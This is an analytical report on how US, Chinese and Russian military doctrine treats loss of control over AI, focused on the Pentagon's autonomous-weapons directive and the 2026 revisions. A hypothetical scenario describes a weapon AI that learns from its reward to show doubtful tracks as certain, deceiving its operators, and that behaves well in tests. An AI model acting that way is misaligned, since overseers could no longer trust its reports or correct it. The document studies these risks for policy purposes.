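# Loss of control over AI in US, Chinese and Russian military doctrine

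## What counts as doctrine, and what losing control means

The United States, China and Russia are all building artificial intelligence (AI) into their drones and missiles, the software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and the networks through which commanders give orders. Military doctrine is the principles that guide how a force organizes and fights. Loss of control over military AI means that a system uses force, or causes some other serious effect, in a way that the people responsible for it did not intend or can no longer stop. Whether the three powers admit this possibility in writing matters because doctrine shapes what engineers build and what officers train for, and because governments can hardly negotiate about a danger that one of them has never acknowledged.

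Official doctrine, broadly defined, is any text that a state or its armed forces issue to direct or guide how forces act. Semi-official writing comes from serving officers, military academies and state defence institutes. It informs policy but is not binding. Three questions apply to both: what kind of loss of control the writers acknowledge, who they are and whom they can command, and what, if anything, they order as a result. A colonel's journal article may describe the same danger as a minister's order, but only the order changes what a force must do.

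### Four ways to lose control of one battery

Suppose an air-defence battery has a radar, missile launchers, and software that classifies aircraft and can fire without further instruction. If it shoots down an aircraft it should have spared, there could be at least four different explanations.

The simplest form of losing control is technical failure, in which the system errs without anyone interfering. For example, software classifies a friendly transport aircraft as a cruise missile when it flies home low and fast with a broken transponder. The Pentagon calls the resulting attack an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against targets that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The engineering remedies are realistic trials, new trials after every software change, and an operator who can check a doubtful track before launch.

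Now suppose that an enemy has broken into the battery's data link and given the transport a false, hostile identity. This is seizure by an adversary, a category that covers deception as well as takeover. The software works as designed, but on false information. Ordinary trials would not have caught the problem unless the testers acted as the enemy, and an operator looking at the same falsified screen would probably have approved the shot. The battery needed authenticated data, tamper-resistant hardware, vetted suppliers and a second sensor on a separate link.

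In machine-speed escalation, automated systems start a battle that neither government chose, without any malfunction or deception. Suppose a foreign reconnaissance plane strays over the border during a crisis. An air-defence battery identifies it correctly and fires, under rules that its commanders loaded weeks earlier. The neighbour's automated defences locate the battery's radar and destroy it. A third system classifies that strike as the start of an attack and launches drones. Within minutes the two countries are fighting. Improving the battery alone cannot remove this danger, because it arises from the interaction of the two sides' forces. The safeguards are built-in pauses, a rule that a person must authorize any shot with political consequences, and arrangements between the governments.

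In the misalignment case, the developers trained the software by rewarding it for every night that nothing hit the base. It learned that firing at anything doubtful earns the most reward and that operators tend to hold fire when they see a doubtful track, so it displays doubtful tracks as certain. The system works and no enemy has tampered with it, but it pursues a goal its users did not intend and gets around the person who might correct it. Trials can miss this, because a capable system may behave well whenever conditions resemble a test. The safeguards are the choice of training objective, methods for inspecting what a system is pursuing, and a shutdown mechanism that the software cannot influence.

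In practice, these categories will overlap. For example, an enemy who corrupts training data could produce a misaligned system. Officials do not always separate the categories either. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses "failure" to cover both coding errors and enemy spoofing.

Governments often answer all these worries by saying where a human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the battery cannot fire until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the battery is active. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction between semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected,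 and autonomous ones, some of which an operator supervises.

Having a human in the loop ensures less control than the phrase suggests. An operator with four seconds to decide and a falsified screen is still in the loop. Human approval is a good check on technical failure when the operator has time to look, but a poor one against deception. It slows escalation only if commanders accept acting more slowly than an opponent who has removed humans from the loop. Against a misaligned system, it is only as reliable as the information the system gives the operator.

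### Who issues the texts, and how much they bind

The word "doctrine" means something different in each of the three countries, which makes careless comparison easy.

In the United States, most of the binding texts are not called doctrine. The *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for how the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, codifies policy in directives, instructions and manuals. The secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside that process. A strategy memorandum of a few pages may therefore carry as much force as a directive that went through months of legal review, if it orders something. Presidential memoranda outrank both, and the department requires its offices to give high priority to writing presidential instructions into its own rules.

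Doctrine in the strict American sense is less binding. Joint publications set out how the armed services fight together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, the military's online doctrine library, describes this doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations", wording that took effect in January 2019. A doctrine note has even less authority. It is a stopgap for subjects that approved publications do not yet cover, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) defines a joint note as "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". An officer of colonel's rank, or a civilian equivalent, can approve its contents before a more senior officer signs it. Notes from a single service call for similar caution.

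The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Development* (2023) distinguishes doctrine from policy and concepts. Policy is directive guidance, doctrine rests on historically proven best practice, and a concept is an unproven idea that does not even count as official advice. Officers who must write doctrine from proven practice have little to draw on for AI failures that no force has yet suffered in war. A gap in American doctrine may reflect that rule as much as any reluctance to admit a danger.

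China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have no single word for doctrine. According to Finkelstein's *The PLA’s New Joint Doctrine* (2021), Chinese officers instead use the terms "operations regulations", "operational methods" and "operations laws". The highest-level document is a set of guidelines on joint operations, issued in November 2020 by the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. It was the first such update in 20 years. Officers are to study and carry out the guidelines, but outsiders cannot read them. Finkelstein had to work from 37 articles about the document, most of which repeated near-identical official phrases, and he judged the published accounts of its contents "extremely superficial by design".

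Foreign analysts therefore rely on the academies' textbooks. The best known is *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's National Defence University has used to train commanders from the rank of senior colonel upwards. *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, treats the book as teaching material rather than doctrine. But its writers probably had access to classified strategy, so changes between editions are a fair indication of what senior officers are learning.

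*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, is harder to classify because an article's authority depends more on its author than on the paper. When a member of the Central Military Commission's training department described the 2020 guidelines in the paper as the pinnacle of the new regulations, Finkelstein treated the description as authoritative. An opinion piece by a researcher with no such post is much weaker evidence of the PLA's position.

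Journals are the largest and most mixed body of Chinese material. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 59 articles closely. People at PLA institutions wrote only 20 of them, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The rest came from authors with other affiliations or none listed. Even a uniformed author may not express the PLA's position, and the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* gives this caution about Chinese strategic writing in general. But according to The National Interest's *China's Military Is Becoming More Powerful by the Day*, one department of the PLA's Academy of Military Science has traditionally led the drafting of operational regulations, so its researchers' articles deserve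 more attention than most.

Much of this literature concerns intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is central. Chinese theorists describe it as the stage after mechanized warfare and informatized warfare, which relies on networks, sensors and precision strikes, though they accept that the stages overlap. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the change. Yet Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war, and that definitions of the term remained deliberately vague. Articles that predict how intelligentized war will unfold usually present one side of a debate among specialists.

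In Russia, by contrast, "Military Doctrine" is the title of a single top-level state document. The Russia Strategic Initiative's *Doctrine Primer* (2022), a US government guide, describes it as a system of officially adopted views on how to prepare for war, prevent it and wage it. The Security Council controls the drafting, the chief of the General Staff contributes, and the president approves the result. The document covers threats and broad aims and gives few instructions to commanders in the field. Russia has published four versions, in 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2014, and as of spring 2022 the president had not signed a new one. The most authoritative Russian text is therefore older than most of the AI systems whose control is now in question.

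Evidence about AI has to come from documents that rank below the president's Military Doctrine. The defence ministry issues concepts, including one on AI in 2022, which carry the ministry's authority but not that of the Military Doctrine. A Russian "concept" is adopted policy, as in the state's Foreign Policy Concept, whereas the U.S. Air Force uses the term for an untested idea. *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal, counts as semi-official writing because officers and military scholars use it to debate what the armed forces should do, but their articles are not binding.

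### What the public record leaves out

All three states keep part of their rules secret, but in different ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell authors to put classified material in a separate appendix whenever possible, so that the rest can circulate on an unclassified network. The full list of joint publications is available only with a military access card, and the Department of War runs a second, classified website for its directives and instructions. A public American text can therefore look complete even when the most important rule is in a restricted document. China withheld all of its 2020 guidelines. If a safeguard is missing from the public record, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist in the American case and weaker still in the Chinese one, while an explicit admission of danger is stronger evidence in both.

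Censorship distorts the Chinese record further. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove entire publications, which would skew any sample. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he read recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that a scholar who urges the PLA to develop a technology probably believes the PLA lacks it. This is a sensible way to read guarded prose, but it can mistake a routine suggestion for an admission of weakness. He chose the 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles to military AI, so they can show that Chinese specialists voice certain worries but not how widely the PLA shares them. Authors inside the PLA also may not know about its latest systems or have permission to discuss them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* reports that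 the PLA has also tightened its management of military theory, with new regulations on its content and the procedures for publishing it.

The intended reader also affects what a text is evidence of. Chinese journal articles are written for other Chinese specialists, so Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to be deliberately misleading. Diplomatic papers and English transcripts of defence ministry press conferences are written for foreigners, and officials have good reason to appear restrained in them. Such texts are good evidence of what a government wants foreigners to believe, and foreigners can quote them back to it later, but they are poor evidence of what it has told its own troops. American publications also have foreign readers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect allies and partner nations to use joint doctrine to understand how US forces operate.

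Readers who don't know Chinese or Russian depend on what CSET and a few other institutions choose to translate or summarize, and on the words translators pick. Finkelstein notes that *gangyao*, the Chinese term for the 2020 joint operations document, can mean essentials, guidelines, outline or compendium. He chose "guidelines" because the PLA had used it in English, but "outline" would sound much less like an order. Translators render *voennaya opasnost'*, a key term in Russia's Military Doctrine, as either "military risk" or "military danger". The Russia Strategic Initiative chose "risk", the milder word, to match the Russian embassy's English version.

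## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, presents few problems of secrecy or translation. The 2012 and 2023 versions are both public, and each binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands that run operations. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement on 25 January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but no new text had been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available to outsiders.

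The main purpose of both versions is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive is therefore based on the premise that autonomous weapons will sometimes fail. It sets out how the department must design, test and approve them. US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which corrects news reports to the contrary.

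### Autonomy, failure and human judgment

The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The classification depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A missile that guides itself to an aircraft chosen by the pilot is semi-autonomous. So is a system that finds, tracks and ranks targets and times the shot, provided that an operator decides what to attack.

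An operator may also choose a group of targets. Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. If an officer sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose both the model and the valley.

The directive defines failure broadly, as any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", including a loss of function that is only perceived. The listed causes are human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy actions and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Enemy actions include cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and other countermeasures. The list is explicitly incomplete, and it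 barely changed between 2012 and 2023.

A sentence the department added in 2023 defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it makes the undersecretary for research and engineering responsible for research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

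The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. The 2012 version counted only force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version covers any use of force against them and considers the commander's intentions as well as the operator's. If an autonomous launcher fires a missile at a friendly aircraft, that is now an unintended engagement even if the missile misses. Collateral damage counts only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted do not count.

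The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither glossary defines the phrase. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one system. The Service also distinguishes judgment from control. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot, but people must decide how, when, where and why to use it. For example, an officer who studied an area, concluded that only enemy vehicles were there, and released a weapon to find and attack them for two hours would have exercised judgment, even if nobody saw the targets before the weapon struck.

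Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an unnamed defence official cited it in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and claimed that troops using autonomous capabilities had always kept a person "in the loop". That phrase appears in neither version of the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. The official may have been describing current practice, but the directive does not require a person in the loop.

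### Where "loss of control" appears

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times. In three cases it adds "to unauthorized parties", which means that an enemy or another intruder takes over the weapon. The other eight don't say who gains control. For instance, developmental testers had to assess the risk of failures leading to "unintended engagements or to loss of control of the system". Read alone, that wording could describe a weapon that nobody controls.

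The drafters probably intended the narrower meaning throughout. The qualified phrase appears in the policy section, which the rest of the document implements, and the enclosure on testing omits the qualifier but refers back to a policy paragraph that includes it. But the glossary did not define the phrase, so the broader reading remained possible.

The 2023 version does not contain the phrase "loss of control". It refers instead, in these or similar words, to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Interference is broader than takeover, since an enemy who jams a drone's navigation interferes with it without steering it. But the new wording always involves an outsider. The passages that might once have covered a weapon that no one controls now mention only failures, unintended engagements and interference.

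There is little reason to think the department meant to narrow its policy. Garamone (2023) reported in the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive was unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" in remarks published by Breaking Defense (2023). The deletion looks like an attempt at clearer language, but the main US rule on autonomous weapons no longer names loss of control as a danger. The 2012 version named it mostly, perhaps only, in the sense of seizure by an adversary.

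### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's strongest safeguard is a review by three senior officials, in addition to the ordinary acquisition process. An autonomous weapon needs their approval before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

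Several types of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by targeting equipment, an exemption added in 2023;
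- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Under both versions, a weapon outside these exemptions can go ahead if senior officials approve it, even if it is designed to attack people. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review but excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption, and the 2023 version has the same effect because it exempts such weapons only when they target equipment.

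The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be incapable of choosing new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version dropped this rule. A drone built to select its own targets after losing its link would instead count as having an autonomous mode, and so would need senior approval. This makes sense if the department expects routine jamming and wants drones that can keep fighting despite it, but it replaces a fixed design limit with case-by-case decisions by officials.

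Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design allows for human judgment and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The reviewers also check how the design and the planned method of use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the weapon is protected against tampering and cyberattack. They also need a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing and for following the department's AI principles.

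Before the military fields a weapon, reviewers must confirm that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, to a standard that reflects the harm a mistaken attack or a hostile intrusion could do. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later, a requirement the 2012 directive did not include. Operators need training in the system's limitations and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Lawyers must have completed a final review.

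The testing rules also apply to exempt weapons, including those that undergo no senior review. After fielding, the military services must retest software changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. The director of operational test and evaluation can order extra tests for each new "operating state", a description of the system's status at a given moment. For example, if an update lets a weapon go directly from searching to firing, when it previously had to pause for confirmation, that change in the permitted sequence of states may require a test of the whole system.

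A more substantial change requires new approval from the senior officials, before development and again before fielding. This applies when changes to algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes caused by machine learning would also require new testing. It is less clear when many small changes add up to a substantial one. If engineers retrain a target-recognition model every week, each version may differ only slightly from the last, but after a year the model may behave very differently from the one the officials approved.

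The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although another paragraph still makes the military services responsible for legal reviews.

Outsiders know almost nothing about how the review process works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When the group asked whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The 2023 revision made the procedure easier to follow by adding a flowchart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the changes as useful clarifications that imposed no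 major new limits.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to give it more information than the public gets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about waivers.

### The power to switch a system off

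The 2023 version incorporated five ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense had adopted in February 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most relevant to loss of control because it requires the department to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

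The ability to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is the most general safeguard in the directive because it applies whatever the cause. A coding error, a spoofed sensor and a goal learned in training would all justify switching the weapon off. But the safeguard works only if someone or something detects the behaviour and the command to stop reaches the weapon. Only the operator-supervised type is, by definition, designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive also permits autonomous weapons without that feature. For a drone beyond radio contact, the only safeguard may be the limits on time and area that engineers set in advance.

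The principle also does not specify how engineers should prove that deactivation works. They can test whether a stop command interrupts an attack and whether it works under jamming. The directive does not require them to test a system that has learned to avoid being stopped.

### Escalation and misalignment

The directive covers technical failure and seizure by an adversary well. Its list of causes includes both, and it assigns named officials to test for them. It covers machine-speed escalation less well. The word "escalation" appears in neither version of the directive, and its central concept, an unintended engagement, does not fit the problem.

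The air-defence battery that fired on the stray reconnaissance plane identified its target correctly and did what its commanders intended. The shot started a war, but by the directive's definitions it was neither a failure nor an unintended engagement.

Some provisions would help indirectly. People who authorize or operate these weapons must follow the rules of engagement, which a commander can use to forbid politically dangerous shots. Limits on time and area keep a weapon from roaming. But officials review weapons one at a time, and the directive describes the adversary as someone who may jam or deceive the system. It doesn't require anyone to examine how the other side's automated forces would respond to a shot that worked as intended.

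The exemptions make this gap wider. Supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review when they protect bases and ships against attacks that leave very little time to react, which is when an operator is least able to reconsider. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, although automated cyberattacks could widen a conflict just as quickly. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. Avoiding duplicate rules is reasonable, but it means that no one reviewing a weapon under Directive 3000.09 has to consider it together with cyber systems.

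The directive covers misalignment somewhat more fully, though it does not use the term. An "inability of the system to perform as intended" could describe a system that pursues the wrong goal. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the system runs. The 2012 version limited this to behaviour caused by complex operating environments. The 2023 version dropped that limit, so testers must now look for emergent behaviour from any source, including the system's training. Together with the requirement for rapid reprogramming and the governable principle, these provisions give the department a basis for acting against a misaligned weapon once someone has recognized that it is misaligned.

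This kind of failure is hard to recognize. The directive requires tests to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements", but such tests cannot reveal that a requirement was wrong. The air-defense battery that learned to display doubtful aircraft as certain threats may satisfy its design requirement very well. It violates the rule that a weapon must give operators transparent feedback, but the operators cannot see the violation because they have only the false display to go by. If the battery defends a base under supervision, it is also exempt from the senior review. The directive has no rule on choosing training objectives and does not require anyone to check whether a system behaves differently when it is being tested.

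The 2023 version of the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It may therefore not cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters, even if commanders come to rely on its recommendations.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), an order to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires an annual review, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* links to concern in the memorandum about the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

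Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He put six questions to the secretary:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including when it results from the recommendations of AI decision-support software?
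2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to exploit autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries manipulate systems in order to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often does it do so?
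6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops such weapons, have staff dedicated to this?

The second and third questions add a political motive to the usual picture of an enemy seizing control of a weapon. An enemy who tricks an American drone into killing civilians in an allied country may gain more from the political reaction than from the strike itself, since the ally might close its bases to US forces. Gallego thought hasty fielding would make this kind of sabotage more attractive. His letter forcefully describes dangers the directive already covers and emphasizes their diplomatic consequences. It does not mention escalation between automated forces or systems that resist correction.

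Gallego wanted answers by 26 June but had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version of the directive under President Biden, was less worried than Gallego because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

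Committees in both chambers of Congress were already working on the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) compared the two drafts. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law and require that people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had championed that principle.

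The Senate draft is also more specific than the directive. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. On its face, the supervision requirement would go well beyond the current rule, which allows weapons that no operator can interrupt. The repository could matter just as much, because misalignment may first appear as a series of odd incidents that no single unit can explain.

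NOTUS rightly pointed out that the draft bill still did not spell out what human judgment would look like. The bill lists features that machines must have, but an operator can have all of them available and still approve a target without thinking. It also relies on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to do the testing, though the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

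The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. Both versions were committee proposals, not law. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final bill. A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was also only a bill.

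Outside government, the debate was about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them, at a time when there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes a larger change. It argues that the weapon now includes the "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right.

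The CSIS proposal addresses a gap, because an error in shared targeting software can affect every weapon that receives its output. But a new definition might not be enough, because if an officer still picks each target from the software's list, the arrangement could count as semi-autonomous and remain exempt from senior review. The Pentagon would also have to decide how much independent checking an officer must do before a choice from that list counts as the officer's own.

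None of these proposals had visibly changed the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the date, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. If it did finish one, the law would still require Hegseth to notify the defence committees and explain his reasons. Meanwhile the Pentagon was pressing ahead with the forces that the directive governs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, on a planned four-star command for uncrewed systems. Officials are to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones it lists cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and guidance to the forces, but not the revision of the directive.

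## US Air Force AI doctrine and the revised joint targeting rules

Directive 3000.09 governs which autonomous weapons the Pentagon may develop and field. Doctrine applies later, when a commander has the weapons and software and must decide how to use them in combat. Two recent American texts cover AI at this stage: an Air Force note from April 2025, and a joint targeting publication that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. The Air Force note warns of escalation at machine speed, which the directive never mentions. The targeting publication reportedly anticipates systems in which software initiates actions and people monitor it.

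### The Air Force's warning

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is authoritative but not directive, meaning it guides airmen but does not give them orders. The Air Force's announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, describes it as a reference for planners that covers the promise and risks of AI.

The Air Force also wanted to promote the technology. According to Self (2025), in *Air Force Doctrine Podcast*, part of the intent was to make airmen of all ranks "comfortable and capable" with AI tools. The podcast's producers also had a commercial AI tool generate a lifelike conversation about the note. This makes the note's warnings more credible, since a service that wants its members to use AI has little reason to exaggerate the dangers.

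The Air Force's most important warning is that delegating decisions to AI may lower the threshold for conflict because machines can act faster than "human firewalls". The term seems to mean people in the chain of command whose hesitation keeps an incident from spreading. In the case of the stray reconnaissance plane, a duty officer who insisted on telephoning headquarters before the next launch would have been such a firewall. The few minutes of delay would be a disadvantage in a battle but might prevent a war.

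The note also warns about poisoned data, meaning training or input data that an enemy has corrupted so that a system learns or concludes the wrong thing. Poisoning data is a form of seizure by an adversary. The note says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, does not exist but that airmen must consider it. That is unusual for a service that wants its doctrine to rest on proven practice. But telling airmen to consider AGI is far from acknowledging that such a system might resist correction, so it is only weak evidence that the Air Force has misalignment in mind.

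### Matching human judgment to the cost of error

The note's main practical guidance is that the degree of human judgment should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Suppose image-recognition software labels 1,000 vehicles a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Intelligence officers use the labels to estimate how much fuel an enemy division is burning. Twenty mistakes barely change the estimate, and the next day's images will probably expose any large error. An analyst can check a small sample of the labels and accept the rest.

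Now suppose the same software, with the same error rate, picks out mobile missile launchers for attack, and one of the 20 vehicles it mislabels is a bus full of civilians. Nobody can reverse that error the next day, so a person should examine every proposed target, preferably using a second source of information. The system needs more human attention in this case because its mistakes do more harm.

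The rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing how people will use the output. Labels that analysts produced for a fuel estimate may end up in a database that another program uses to draw up a target list, where errors that were tolerable in the estimate no longer are. An average error rate is also a poor guide if an enemy has poisoned the data, because the software could be right 98 percent of the time and still miss the vehicles the enemy wants to hide.

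Escalation is even harder to fit into the rule, which covers the case of the reconnaissance plane only if "error" includes identifying a target correctly and then firing with disastrous political consequences. A narrow reading would exclude the danger that the Air Force describes in its discussion of human firewalls.

### What the new targeting doctrine reportedly contains

In joint targeting, commanders and their staffs choose targets, rank them and decide what to do about each one. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a revised doctrine for this process in April. The public knows the text only through that report and other outlets' accounts of it.

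According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human operator initiates each action, with possible systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's description of these as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

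The size of this change would depend on what "actions" means. AI could initiate a search by sending a drone to photograph a suspicious building, or a nomination by adding the building to a list for officers to review. Neither step uses force. If AI could also initiate the strike, leaving an officer a few seconds to cancel, the human role would be very different. Amoussou's wording, "certain steps of the process", fits the milder readings. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, concludes that the phrase ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words do not establish this, and he treats the change as accomplished when Amoussou describes it as a possibility.

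*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes a statement that neither Amoussou nor Wondrasek reports: the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an obvious interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, but its account of AI initiating actions under human control matches Amoussou's and Wondrasek's.

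Wondrasek also quotes passages from the doctrine acknowledging that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but he finds no ethical guidelines to go with them. Over-reliance makes technical failures more dangerous because the person who should catch errors stops looking for them. None of the three accounts mentions a warning about escalation.

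A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from various operations. If so, the work began well before the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. A defence official added that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That assurance does not cover future tools, which are the subject of the disputed passage.

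### Unreleased rather than secret

None of these accounts describes the new doctrine as classified. Amoussou calls it an internal document that the Pentagon has not officially published, and Wondrasek writes that only the 2018 edition is public. The Joint Staff has long restricted access to some unclassified documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Current List of CJCSG/I/M/Ns* (2017), a catalogue of the chairman's directives, includes some that only users with military or government internet addresses could open.

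The Joint Staff released an earlier edition of the targeting doctrine in 2013 after Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, filed a freedom of information request, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The 2018 edition is also available through a freedom of information release. The 2026 text is therefore probably unclassified but restricted, perhaps with a classified appendix. If so, a request could eventually make most of it public. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether the doctrine includes safeguards that the press accounts left out.

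### How the 2018 edition assigns decisions

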